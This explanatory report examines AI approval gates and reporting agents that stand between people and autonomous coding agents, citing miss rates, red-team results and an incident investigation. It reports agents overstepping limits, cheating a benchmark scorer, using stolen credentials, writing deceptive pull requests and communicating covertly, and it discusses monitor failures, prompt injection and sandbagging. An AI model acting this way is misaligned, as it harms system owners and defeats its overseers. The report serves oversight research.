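# Trusting an AI Intermediary Between People and Autonomous Agents

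## What is an AI intermediary, and what does adding one ask us to trust?

An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between people and the AI agents that work for them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act, observe the outcome and repeat. These agents write and run code, search the web and handle files, sometimes for hours without a pause. People who cannot follow all of this work have begun to use a second AI system to allow or block the agents' actions, report on them, or assign the work, so they now depend on the intermediary as well as the agents.

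A programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code. Some branches are only on the programmer's own machine (local branches), and others are on a server that colleagues also use (remote branches). The agent lists the remote branches, writes a pattern that matches the old ones, and issues a command to delete them. Before the command runs, a second model receives the programmer's request and the command, and decides whether the request authorises the command. This example is adapted from Anthropic's log of real incidents in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The second model is part of auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic designed auto mode to block the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to undo, and the programmer may have meant only the local branches.

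### Three roles

The second model in this chain is an approval gate, an intermediary that allows or blocks an action before it happens. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has one. Codex works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and must request approval to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends those requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. The reviewer returns a decision and a rationale. If it refuses, Codex must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that Codex needs permission at the same points as before, but from a different reviewer.

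A reporter reads the agents' records afterwards and tells people what happened. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, reads a whole collection of agent runs and writes a report that cites the runs behind each claim. Investigators have also used AI this way on real incidents. In the most prominent case, in August 2026, three outside researchers had to reconstruct how several hundred OpenAI agents came to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

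A coordinator turns a person's request into instructions for other agents and collects their results. Claude Code has an experimental feature called agent teams, in which one session acts as team lead, assigns tasks to the others and, according to Anthropic, synthesises their results. The roles overlap in practice, since a team lead that summarises its workers' results for the person is also a reporter and can make mistakes in either role.

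### Why people add the layer

The most obvious reason to add an intermediary is the volume of decisions. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files, so developers faced dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97 percent of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed, so they were evidently capable of refusing when they stopped to read. OpenAI reports that people using Codex also approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack the expertise, are tired, or both. Some avoid the prompts by setting a standing rule that allows any command beginning with "python", which in practice allows nearly anything.

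Records pose the same problem. A single agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the words and word-pieces that language models process. For the Hugging Face investigation, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, the journalist Albergotti (2026) put the transcripts at roughly 10,000 novels' worth of text. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to read them, and judged that a similar investigation without such help would have been completely infeasible in the time.

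The idea of a non-human go-between is a little older than these products. Padmanabhan Poti and Stanton (2024), in *Mediating Explainer for Human Autonomy Teaming*, proposed one for operations in which people work alongside autonomous machines, with naval mine clearance as their example. They reasoned from agency theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent). The principal sees only what comes back, and must spend time and money to find out what the agent is doing and why. This information gap grows with autonomous AI systems, because people and machines share no common picture of the task and nobody can take in the full reasoning of several systems in real time. Better explanations from each machine would therefore not be enough. The proposed explainer would gather information from all of them, cut it to fit the workload of the person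 in charge, and also answer to auditors and the wider public. It would also lack the fear of punishment that can stop people in human teams from passing bad news upwards.

Padmanabhan Poti and Stanton proposed this as a concept and did not test it. They granted that when the machines have little autonomy, adding an explainer would raise the further question of whether to trust it, and that the explainer becomes more useful as machines make more of the decisions. The problem seems larger than that, because people who find the machines' reasoning too complex to check cannot check the explainer's account against that reasoning either. An explainer closes the information gap only if it is easier to check than the systems it explains; otherwise, the gap moves to between the person and the explainer.

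### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Research on trust in machines long predates language models, and most of it takes its terms from one review, Lee and See (2004). *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine do the job. People usually rely on machines they trust, but workload, time pressure and confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. A programmer without much trust in an approval gate may still switch it on to avoid two hundred prompts a day.

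People can also trust a machine too much or too little. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the machine can do and distrust when it falls short, and they give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See say trust should also distinguish between a machine's functions. This matters for intermediaries because a gate may be excellent at recognising a destructive command and mediocre at working out whether the user wanted it. A single level of trust in the gate would be wrong for at least one of those functions.

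Trust should match trustworthiness. *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications* (Fettweis, Grünberg and colleagues, 2024) treats trustworthiness as an objective property of a system and trust as a subjective state of a person. Either can change without the other. The paper gives the example of several mobile phones whose sales fell after the press reported battery and overheating faults. The phones had been just as faulty before the reports, and the press, acting as a go-between, had changed only what people knew about them.

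The trustworthiness of an approval gate depends largely on how often it lets a harmful action through (a miss) and how often it blocks a harmless one (a false alarm). For a reporter, the equivalent errors are leaving out a harmful fact and flagging a harmless one. A stricter gate has fewer misses but more false alarms. These error rates are easy to misread because harmful actions are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and that the gate misses one in ten harmful actions and blocks one in a hundred harmless ones. It stops nine harmful actions and about a hundred harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes even though the gate is a good one.

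### Levels of autonomy

How much this matters depends on how much the person has left to the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's remaining role. The table illustrates each role with the example of the programmer and the old branches.

| Level | The person's role | What the person does | With the old branches |
|---|---|---|---|
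| 1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | Picks each branch and has the agent draft the command |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Handles the remote branches and leaves the local ones to the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives direction and feedback while the agent leads | Tells the agent which branches colleagues still use |
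| 4 | Approver | Answers only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential | Says yes or no to the finished delete command |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | Finds the deletion in the log |

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it has to consult its user before every step. They warn that at level 4, people who have stopped paying attention may approve actions without really considering them, and they leave open how to prevent this.

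Their "user" is whoever issues the initial request, human or not, so a coordinator is the user of the agents below it, and the person is a user of the coordinator only. An approval gate fits the definition less neatly, since it requests nothing, but it does the approver's job. When a programmer switches on a gate, the agent still stops for approval at the same points, so its behaviour still places it at level 4. But the programmer, who used to give that approval, has moved most of the way to level 5, though auto mode does return to the person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. We can therefore no longer infer from an agent's level how closely a human is supervising it.

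### Four things to trust

Adding the intermediary means the programmer has to trust four more things: the intermediary's competence, the fidelity of what it passes on, its independence from the agent, and the programmer's own ability to judge it. Any of these can fail even if the agent doesn't change. In all the variations that follow, the agent interprets whatever instruction it receives in the same way and issues the same command to delete remote branches.

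Competence fails when the gate misjudges either what the command will do or whether the user agreed to it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode recognised the danger but misjudged consent. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the gate accepted this as permission to overwrite the shared history, which the user had never mentioned. The same error would allow the deletion of the old branches, since "clean up" sounds like permission to delete something. The gate can also make the opposite error and block a command the user agreed to. If the programmer had named each remote branch and the gate still blocked the command, the programmer would lose only some time and patience.

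Fidelity matters most for coordinators and reporters. Suppose the programmer's request goes first to a coordinator, which passes it down as "delete all remote branches older than ninety days", and the receiving agent carries out that instruction correctly. A gate that watches only that agent would find nothing wrong because, as Anthropic points out, the coordinator's instruction appears where the user's message normally would and the task looks fully authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the instruction at the handoff from coordinator to agent. Reports can also lose meaning on the way back to the programmer. If a reporter accurately writes "removed 14 old branches", the programmer may still not learn until Monday that the branches were on the shared server and that one held a colleague's unfinished work.

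A competent gate is not necessarily independent of the agent. It can have a low miss rate on average and still miss exactly the errors that this agent makes. If gate and agent run on the same model, or on models with similar training, both may take "old branches" to include the remote ones. The gate then approves the command for the same reason that the agent proposed it, so its approval adds very little. Errors that two systems tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. The agent can also influence the gate directly, by assuring it that the branches are the agent's own and safe to remove. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from auto mode's gate to prevent this. Reporters can't be protected this way because they must read the agent's words, and Wijk and colleagues found that their AI analysts would often adopt the perspective of the agent under review.

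The programmer can misjudge the intermediary even if everything else holds. Suppose the gate in the earlier invented example were replaced with a much worse one that misses five harmful actions in ten. Over the same 10,000 actions, the good gate blocks about 109 and the bad one about 105. The programmer couldn't tell them apart by the number of blocks, and nearly all the blocks they look into will be false alarms in both cases. The good gate lets one harmful action pass and the bad one lets five pass, but at the time these look just like the thousands of harmless actions around them. A programmer who judges from daily experience will therefore learn a good deal about false alarms and almost nothing about misses until the damage shows. This makes it hard to calibrate trust, because the programmer may distrust a good gate whose false alarms are irritating or trust a bad one that has been lucky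 so far.

### The recursion

Fettweis and colleagues describe the general form of this problem in their work on communications networks. Most people cannot measure whether a technical system is trustworthy, so they rely on third parties such as reviewers, certifiers and auditors, which Fettweis and colleagues call mediators. This creates what they call a recursive challenge, because the mediator's trustworthiness influences the trustworthiness of its verdict. They claim only that it has an influence, but for a person who has only the verdict to go on, the verdict can be no more trustworthy than the mediator.

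Elementary probability shows why. Let *m* be the gate's miss rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. When the gate allows an action, the odds that the action is harmful change by a fixed factor:

odds after approval = odds before approval × *m* / (1 − *f*)

For the good gate in the example, the factor is about 0.1, so approval cuts the odds of harm roughly tenfold. For the bad gate it is about 0.5, so approval only halves the odds. If *m* equals 1 − *f*, the gate allows harmful and harmless actions equally often, the factor is 1, and approval gives no information. The programmer sees the same word, "allowed", in every case. To know how much approval lowers the odds of harm, the programmer needs a figure for *m* from somebody, such as the company that built the gate, an outside tester, or perhaps another AI system, and that figure is again a mediator's verdict.

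Ken Thompson made a related point about compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run. He argued that anyone who runs a program also relies on every tool that helped produce it, mostly without being able to inspect those tools. Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) apply this to chains of coding agents. If a developer approves one agent's design without ever rereading it line by line, and a second agent writes code from it, the developer relies on the first agent through the second agent's work. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* argues that models of trust with only one truster and one trusted party do not directly address such a chain.

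Fettweis and colleagues suggest reducing this dependence by regulating the mediators, which makes institutions responsible for part of an engineering problem, and by keeping the underlying system open to inspection, so that the minority of people who can assess it can catch a mediator that misbehaves. Providing evidence with a verdict also helps. A reader who follows a citation in a Docent report back to the agent's run can check that claim directly. But the citations cover only what the reporter included, so the reader still depends on the reporter for anything it left out.

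## How well does an AI intermediary decide which actions to allow?

Published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode range from about 6 percent to 81 percent, mainly because testers chose different harmful actions and partly because auto mode doesn't check some actions. Auto mode is a good main case because Anthropic has described in detail how it works, outsiders have tested it, and many people now use it without choosing it. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. Anthropic's own test figures cover only Claude Code.

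### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and, for example, use a password it happened to find. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared server as a test machine. An attacker may have hidden instructions in a web page or file the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice. Anthropic tuned the gate to overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both.

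Most actions never reach the gate. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or the user's employer has written. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule requires the user's approval, and an allow rule usually lets the action run. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as those that cover any "python" command. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit those in the project folder, apart from a few protected ones. Anthropic reasons that developers keep a history of their project files and can review these edits later. Everything else goes to the gate, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), requests to websites and messages to other agents.

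The intermediary ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default. The model first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, it reviews the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and this second verdict decides whether the action runs. Most actions need only the first check, which saves compute, and the second removes most of the first's false alarms.

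The model's fixed instructions tell it to judge what an action would really do and to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the model should judge the script and not the harmless-looking command that starts it. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* divides the prohibitions into hard and soft ones. The built-in hard rule forbids sending private data outside, and nothing the user says can lift it. A soft rule, such as the one against force-pushing (overwriting the shared history of the code), can be overridden by a listed exception or by a message in which the user describes the exact action, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push but "clean up the repo" does not.

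When the gate blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get round the block. At Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The gate blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. A false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, decisions return to the user until the user approves the blocked action, which requires somebody at the keyboard. At launch, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached this limit. According to the current documentation, the agent now carries on working, but the blocked action still does not run.

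### What the gate reads

The gate reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the gate to allow an action. It also removes the results of the agent's earlier actions, because an attacker's instructions would arrive in those results. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to a web address. The gate never reads the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask the agent to post passwords.

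Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. The gate did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and results, perhaps because a longer transcript includes more of the agent's framing. When it received only the actions, without the user's messages, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

This design leaves the gate without some of the context it needs. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the gate can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. It also can't read the output of a command that would show whether a code repository is public. Anthropic has since had Claude Code supply a few such facts itself, including whether the destination of an upload is public and whether a destructive command would discard unsaved work. In long sessions, only a written rule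 is certain to last. A user can say "don't push until I review", and the gate will treat this as a prohibition, but it finds the prohibition by rereading the conversation each time. If the software shortens the conversation and drops that message, the gate no longer applies the prohibition.

OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice for Codex's Auto-review, whose reviewer can read the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts, but rarely does. This access gives it more information but also exposes it to more persuasion. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) treats how much context a gate should get as an unsettled question, since more context also raises costs, slows decisions and leaves more room for prompt injection.

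### The first results

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for auto mode on three sets of actions. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused at the time or somebody had flagged later, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside.

| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data theft |
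|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick filter, then slower look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check cut the false alarms from about 850 (8.5 percent of harmless actions) to about 40 (0.4 percent), but the full gate let through about nine of the 52 overeager actions, where the filter alone would have let through three or four. By the formula in the previous section, approval by the filter alone would cut the odds of harm about fourteenfold, while approval by the full gate cuts them about sixfold. The full gate therefore gives much less protection, but the filter alone would hardly be usable, because a session would reach the limit of twenty blocks after roughly 235 harmless actions and the user would be answering prompts again. With the full gate, reaching that limit takes about 5,000 harmless actions.

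Anthropic called the 17 percent "the honest number". It comes from only 52 cases, so it is imprecise, and somebody had noticed all 52. Overeager actions that nobody noticed could be easier or harder for the gate to catch, so the figure may not apply to them.

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were the misjudgements of consent described in the previous section. Besides reading too much into a vague request, the gate could treat a user's approval of one action as approval of the next similar one. Anthropic tried rewriting the gate's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Under the stricter rules in the current documentation, an approval has to name the detail that makes the action dangerous, such as the branch in a force-push, and it covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission. But these rules are still instructions to a language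 model, and a new measurement is needed to know how reliably it follows them.

*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for AI agents, tested auto mode inside Claude Code because Anthropic has not released the source code. When the user's input included the instruction to take an action, auto mode allowed every action tested. Anthropic intends this for most actions, since an explicit request overrides a soft rule, but it means auto mode gives little protection against a user's own bad ideas.

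Whether a 17 percent miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn all checks off, and "arguably a regression" for people who read every action carefully before approving it.

### The gate against human reviewers

Few people seem to read every action carefully. For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

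The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode caught 937, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught just six of the 116 that auto mode missed, so adding them as a second check after auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts, which fits what psychologists know about complacency. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat.

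The gap is too large to dismiss, but Anthropic funded the study and sells the product. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and people may read more carefully when the code is theirs, though knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether a few testers were consistently careful while most were careless. Anthropic also didn't report a false-alarm rate for either the testers or the AI in the planted-command test.

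I think the choice of commands would matter more than any of these if the gap were smaller. The commands in the study were clearly dangerous, whereas the gate typically misses dangerous actions that the user seems to have half-authorised. Real users have an advantage over hired testers in judging such actions, because they know what they meant. The study is therefore strong evidence that auto mode handles plainly dangerous commands better than users who click out of habit, but not that it beats an attentive user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones that serve real customers) themselves.

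Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

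These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews for Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each step by hand whenever a session touches production systems. If many users do this, manual sessions contain more of the work that could cause serious harm, and they would look worse even if both kinds of review were equally good. The safety systems may also flag manual and auto mode sessions for different reasons, in which case the shares of harmful sessions among those flagged are not comparable.

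Vorwerck also reports that about 10 percent of Gusto's session transcripts contained a block, and treats this as evidence that the gate is useful. It may be, but false alarms alone could produce a similar figure. At the false-alarm rate Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 percent chance of containing at least one block.

### Ambiguous requests

The 81 percent comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by academics at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. They wrote 128 requests with a clear aim but an unclear scope, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The tasks were deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items their wording could match, and whether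 the items were in a low-risk or high-risk environment. The authorised items sat next to similarly named items belonging to other people, and an answer key listed exactly which items each request authorised.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another model, Claude Opus, compared each action with the answer key. A human checker agreed with Claude Opus on 44 of 50 sampled actions. By this count, 142 of the 253 actions went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81 percent).

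Over a third of the 253 actions never reached the gate, because they were edits to files in the project folder. Ji and colleagues give the example of a coworker's job on the cluster. The gate blocks an agent's command to cancel the job, but if the agent deletes the job's entry from a file in the project folder, the edit goes through without review. The agents often edited the file because they couldn't find the usual command, and they were not trying to evade the gate.

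Even on the actions it reviewed, the gate performed badly. It allowed 64 of the 91 harmful ones (70 percent) and 47 of the 69 harmless ones (68 percent). Because these shares are almost equal, the previous section's formula implies that approval carried almost no information. Approval was more informative in the job-cancelling tasks, where auto mode allowed 53 percent of all harmful actions and 89 percent of all harmless ones. Still, the overall benefit was small. Agents finished 32.8 percent of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7 percent with no checks.

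The gate was less likely to allow commands that named many targets at once than a command that deleted one branch belonging to somebody else. Ji and colleagues suggest that it responded to a command's breadth without checking whether the user had authorised each target. Their breakdown is exploratory, and the mix of tasks explains part of the pattern. But their explanation fits the gate's design, because the gate doesn't read the results that would show who owns a branch.

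The miss rates of 17 percent and 81 percent can both be right because they were measured on different sets of harmful actions. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work in which an agent overstepped and somebody noticed. Ji and colleagues designed their cases to be at the boundary of what the user had authorised, and they say their result does not contradict Anthropic's. A user's own miss rate depends on how common each kind of action is. If, hypothetically, one in ten of an agent's harmful actions were ambiguous and the rest resembled Anthropic's cases, the gate would miss about 23 percent. Somebody who gives vague instructions on shared systems should expect a higher miss rate.

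Ji and colleagues tested the April 2026 version. Anthropic has since changed the model behind the gate and added rules aimed at these situations, including one against deleting things the agent did not create unless the user named them. The rate may well be lower now. But ordinary edits in the project folder still skip the gate, so that part of the problem remains for any project that keeps live settings or records there.

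### Harm hidden inside a tool

The gate can also allow a command whose text doesn't show the damage it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes the standard command, "make clean && make". In one project this deletes only the build folder, but in another, a configuration file defines "clean" so that it also deletes the source code and its history. A gate that judges from the text receives the same command in both cases. Auto mode's instruction to judge the script behind a command helps when the agent wrote the script during the session, but not when the script was already in the project, because the gate never receives the contents of files that the agent reads.

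Wu and colleagues, at Singapore Management University, built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and paired each with a harmless task that uses the same request and command. Harm occurred in 71.6 percent of the dangerous tasks with no approval step and in 62.7 percent with auto mode. On a broader set of 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, the figures were 19.7 and 14.8 percent. These tests, from October 2026, are newer than the default setting, but they measure auto mode's design more than the product on sale, because Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model to approve actions and an open Chinese model as the agent. They also ran the agent without an approval step in different software, so the approval step may not account for the whole difference.

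The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox with no network access, then gives the approving model a short report of what changed. If the model refuses, Caper undoes all the changes. When the researchers replaced auto mode's gate in Claude Code with Caper, using the same models, harm from the hidden tools fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent, and harm on the broader benchmark fell from 14.8 to 10.0 percent.

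The improvement came from evidence about what the command had done, not from a stricter gate. In a separate test, the same approving model read the whole conversation but got no report. Harm fell to 17.6 percent, but the model blocked 62 percent of the harmless twins, compared with 1 percent when it had the report. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the hidden-tool tasks, so an outside test would be useful. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the machine, and a tool may behave differently when it runs again outside the sandbox.

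### Deliberate attacks

Attackers, unlike overeager agents and vague users, deliberately try to defeat the gate. In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, the AI safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the gate, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, and Apollo tested it again. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The gate also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, catching about half of those it had previously missed while missing about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

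OpenAI has published similar tests of Auto-review, which judges only actions that would leave Codex's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this works with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, Codex would have had to interrupt someone for all 720. Codex also halts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews.

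In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review caught 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3 percent of prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The second figure drops to 90.2 percent if it includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the cases Auto-review allowed were not serious. These tests don't cover harm from actions inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tasks would not have reached it.

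Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, to compare Claude's auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review. In July 2026, the firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic did not have access to the scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which left out protections that the companies build into theirs. OpenAI also released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

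The zero is a good result for Claude Code as a whole, but it is little evidence of how well the gate works. With every check turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, which is less than one success in 720 attempts. The models resisted nearly every attack themselves, so the gate had almost nothing left to stop. The test is more informative about OpenAI's gate, Auto-review. Without it, 19.03 percent of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, and Auto-review stopped roughly seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

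Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who follows prompt injection closely on his blog, accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later in August an outside researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of trials, using an attack that was not among the 72 scenarios.

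## How faithfully does an AI intermediary report what agents did?

When researchers ask AI reporters to look for a particular kind of misconduct in agents' records, the best ones find at least about 80 percent of it and wrongly flag about one harmless record in twenty. They do much worse when they have to decide what is worth reporting. In a benchmark of open-ended investigation, the top models covered only about half of the findings human investigators had drawn from the same records. People need open-ended accounts most after a serious incident, and the best-documented case is the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

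### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. OpenAI then let in the three outside investigators: Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked for six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and they used about $400,000 worth.

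Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search about 1,300 transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or trying to warn them. The model went through the transcripts in pieces, listed the entries that matched, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI analyst, sometimes with sub-agents of its own, then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read the write-ups and as many of the underlying passages as they could, but they saw much of the evidence only through these two layers of AI analysis.

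The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators often found it hard to understand the writing or tell from it what mattered. They didn't have time to read much of the final analysis from three of the twelve sweeps. The AI's reports left them with a smaller version of the problem they had used AI to solve.

Some of the analysts' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect there are other errors they never caught, and they believe a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that the outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The analysts were about as capable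 as the agents they studied, but this did not make the agents easy to understand. A single analyst could take in only a tiny fraction of the transcripts at once.

One case illustrates the analysts' tendency to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under review. An agent used stolen credentials to open a draft pull request in a private Hugging Face repository. The proposed change was malicious, and the agent gave it an innocuous, inaccurate description. The investigators considered the AI analyst's write-up substantially misleading because it did not clearly state that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They then had another AI analyst review the episode, and it concluded that the original write-up may have *overstated* the concern, because the agent had approval from "the board" and, as far as the agent knew, may have had the repository owner's approval too.

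"The board" was the agents' own unauthorised message board. Albergotti compares relying on its approval to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved the job. The other agents had no authority over Hugging Face's code, and an agent that gets in with stolen credentials has good reason to doubt that the owner consents. The investigators do not accuse either analyst of inventing events. Both analysts misjudged what the events meant, so checking the passages they relied on might not have exposed the error, at least to a reader who didn't know what "the board" was. The extra review made things worse, since anyone who trusted it would have been less worried than before.

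Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that either analyst had deliberately understated the deception. But they say their method offered no protection against an analyst doing so, and they are not confident they would have noticed. They had some reason to worry, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the incident, and reading about collusion might have made an analyst more likely to collude.

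Without AI analysts, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 550 novels' worth of text a day, based on Albergotti's estimate of the total. The AI analysts did some of the work well. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators used AI to help build a method for estimating them. They tested the method by hiding times they already knew, and the median error over about 139,000 tests was 12 seconds. They also drew 100 random messages from the board and had an AI analyst search for the exact action that wrote each one, and it found 93 of them.

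Both of these tasks have checkable answers, since a time is right or wrong and an action either wrote the message or did not. The investigators had no comparable test for whether a write-up described an agent's conduct fairly, and they trusted their analysts least on this task.

### Catch rates on labelled transcripts

Researchers need transcripts in which they already know what happened to measure how often a reporter misses misconduct. METR built *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, for this purpose. It had been using AI monitors to look for misbehaviour when it evaluated new models, but had no reliable way to tell how much they missed. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts by hand. They found that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 contained some behaviour of interest. The test results cover only these reviewed transcripts.

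METR focused on two kinds of misbehaviour. In reward hacking, an agent gets a good score by cheating, for example by ignoring the rules of the task. In sandbagging, an agent deliberately performs worse than it can. METR found 103 cases of agents reward hacking unprompted, but no serious cases of unprompted sandbagging. It therefore instructed a model to sandbag, and had another model remove any mention of those instructions from the transcripts. Each monitor read a transcript in chunks and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10 with a reason.

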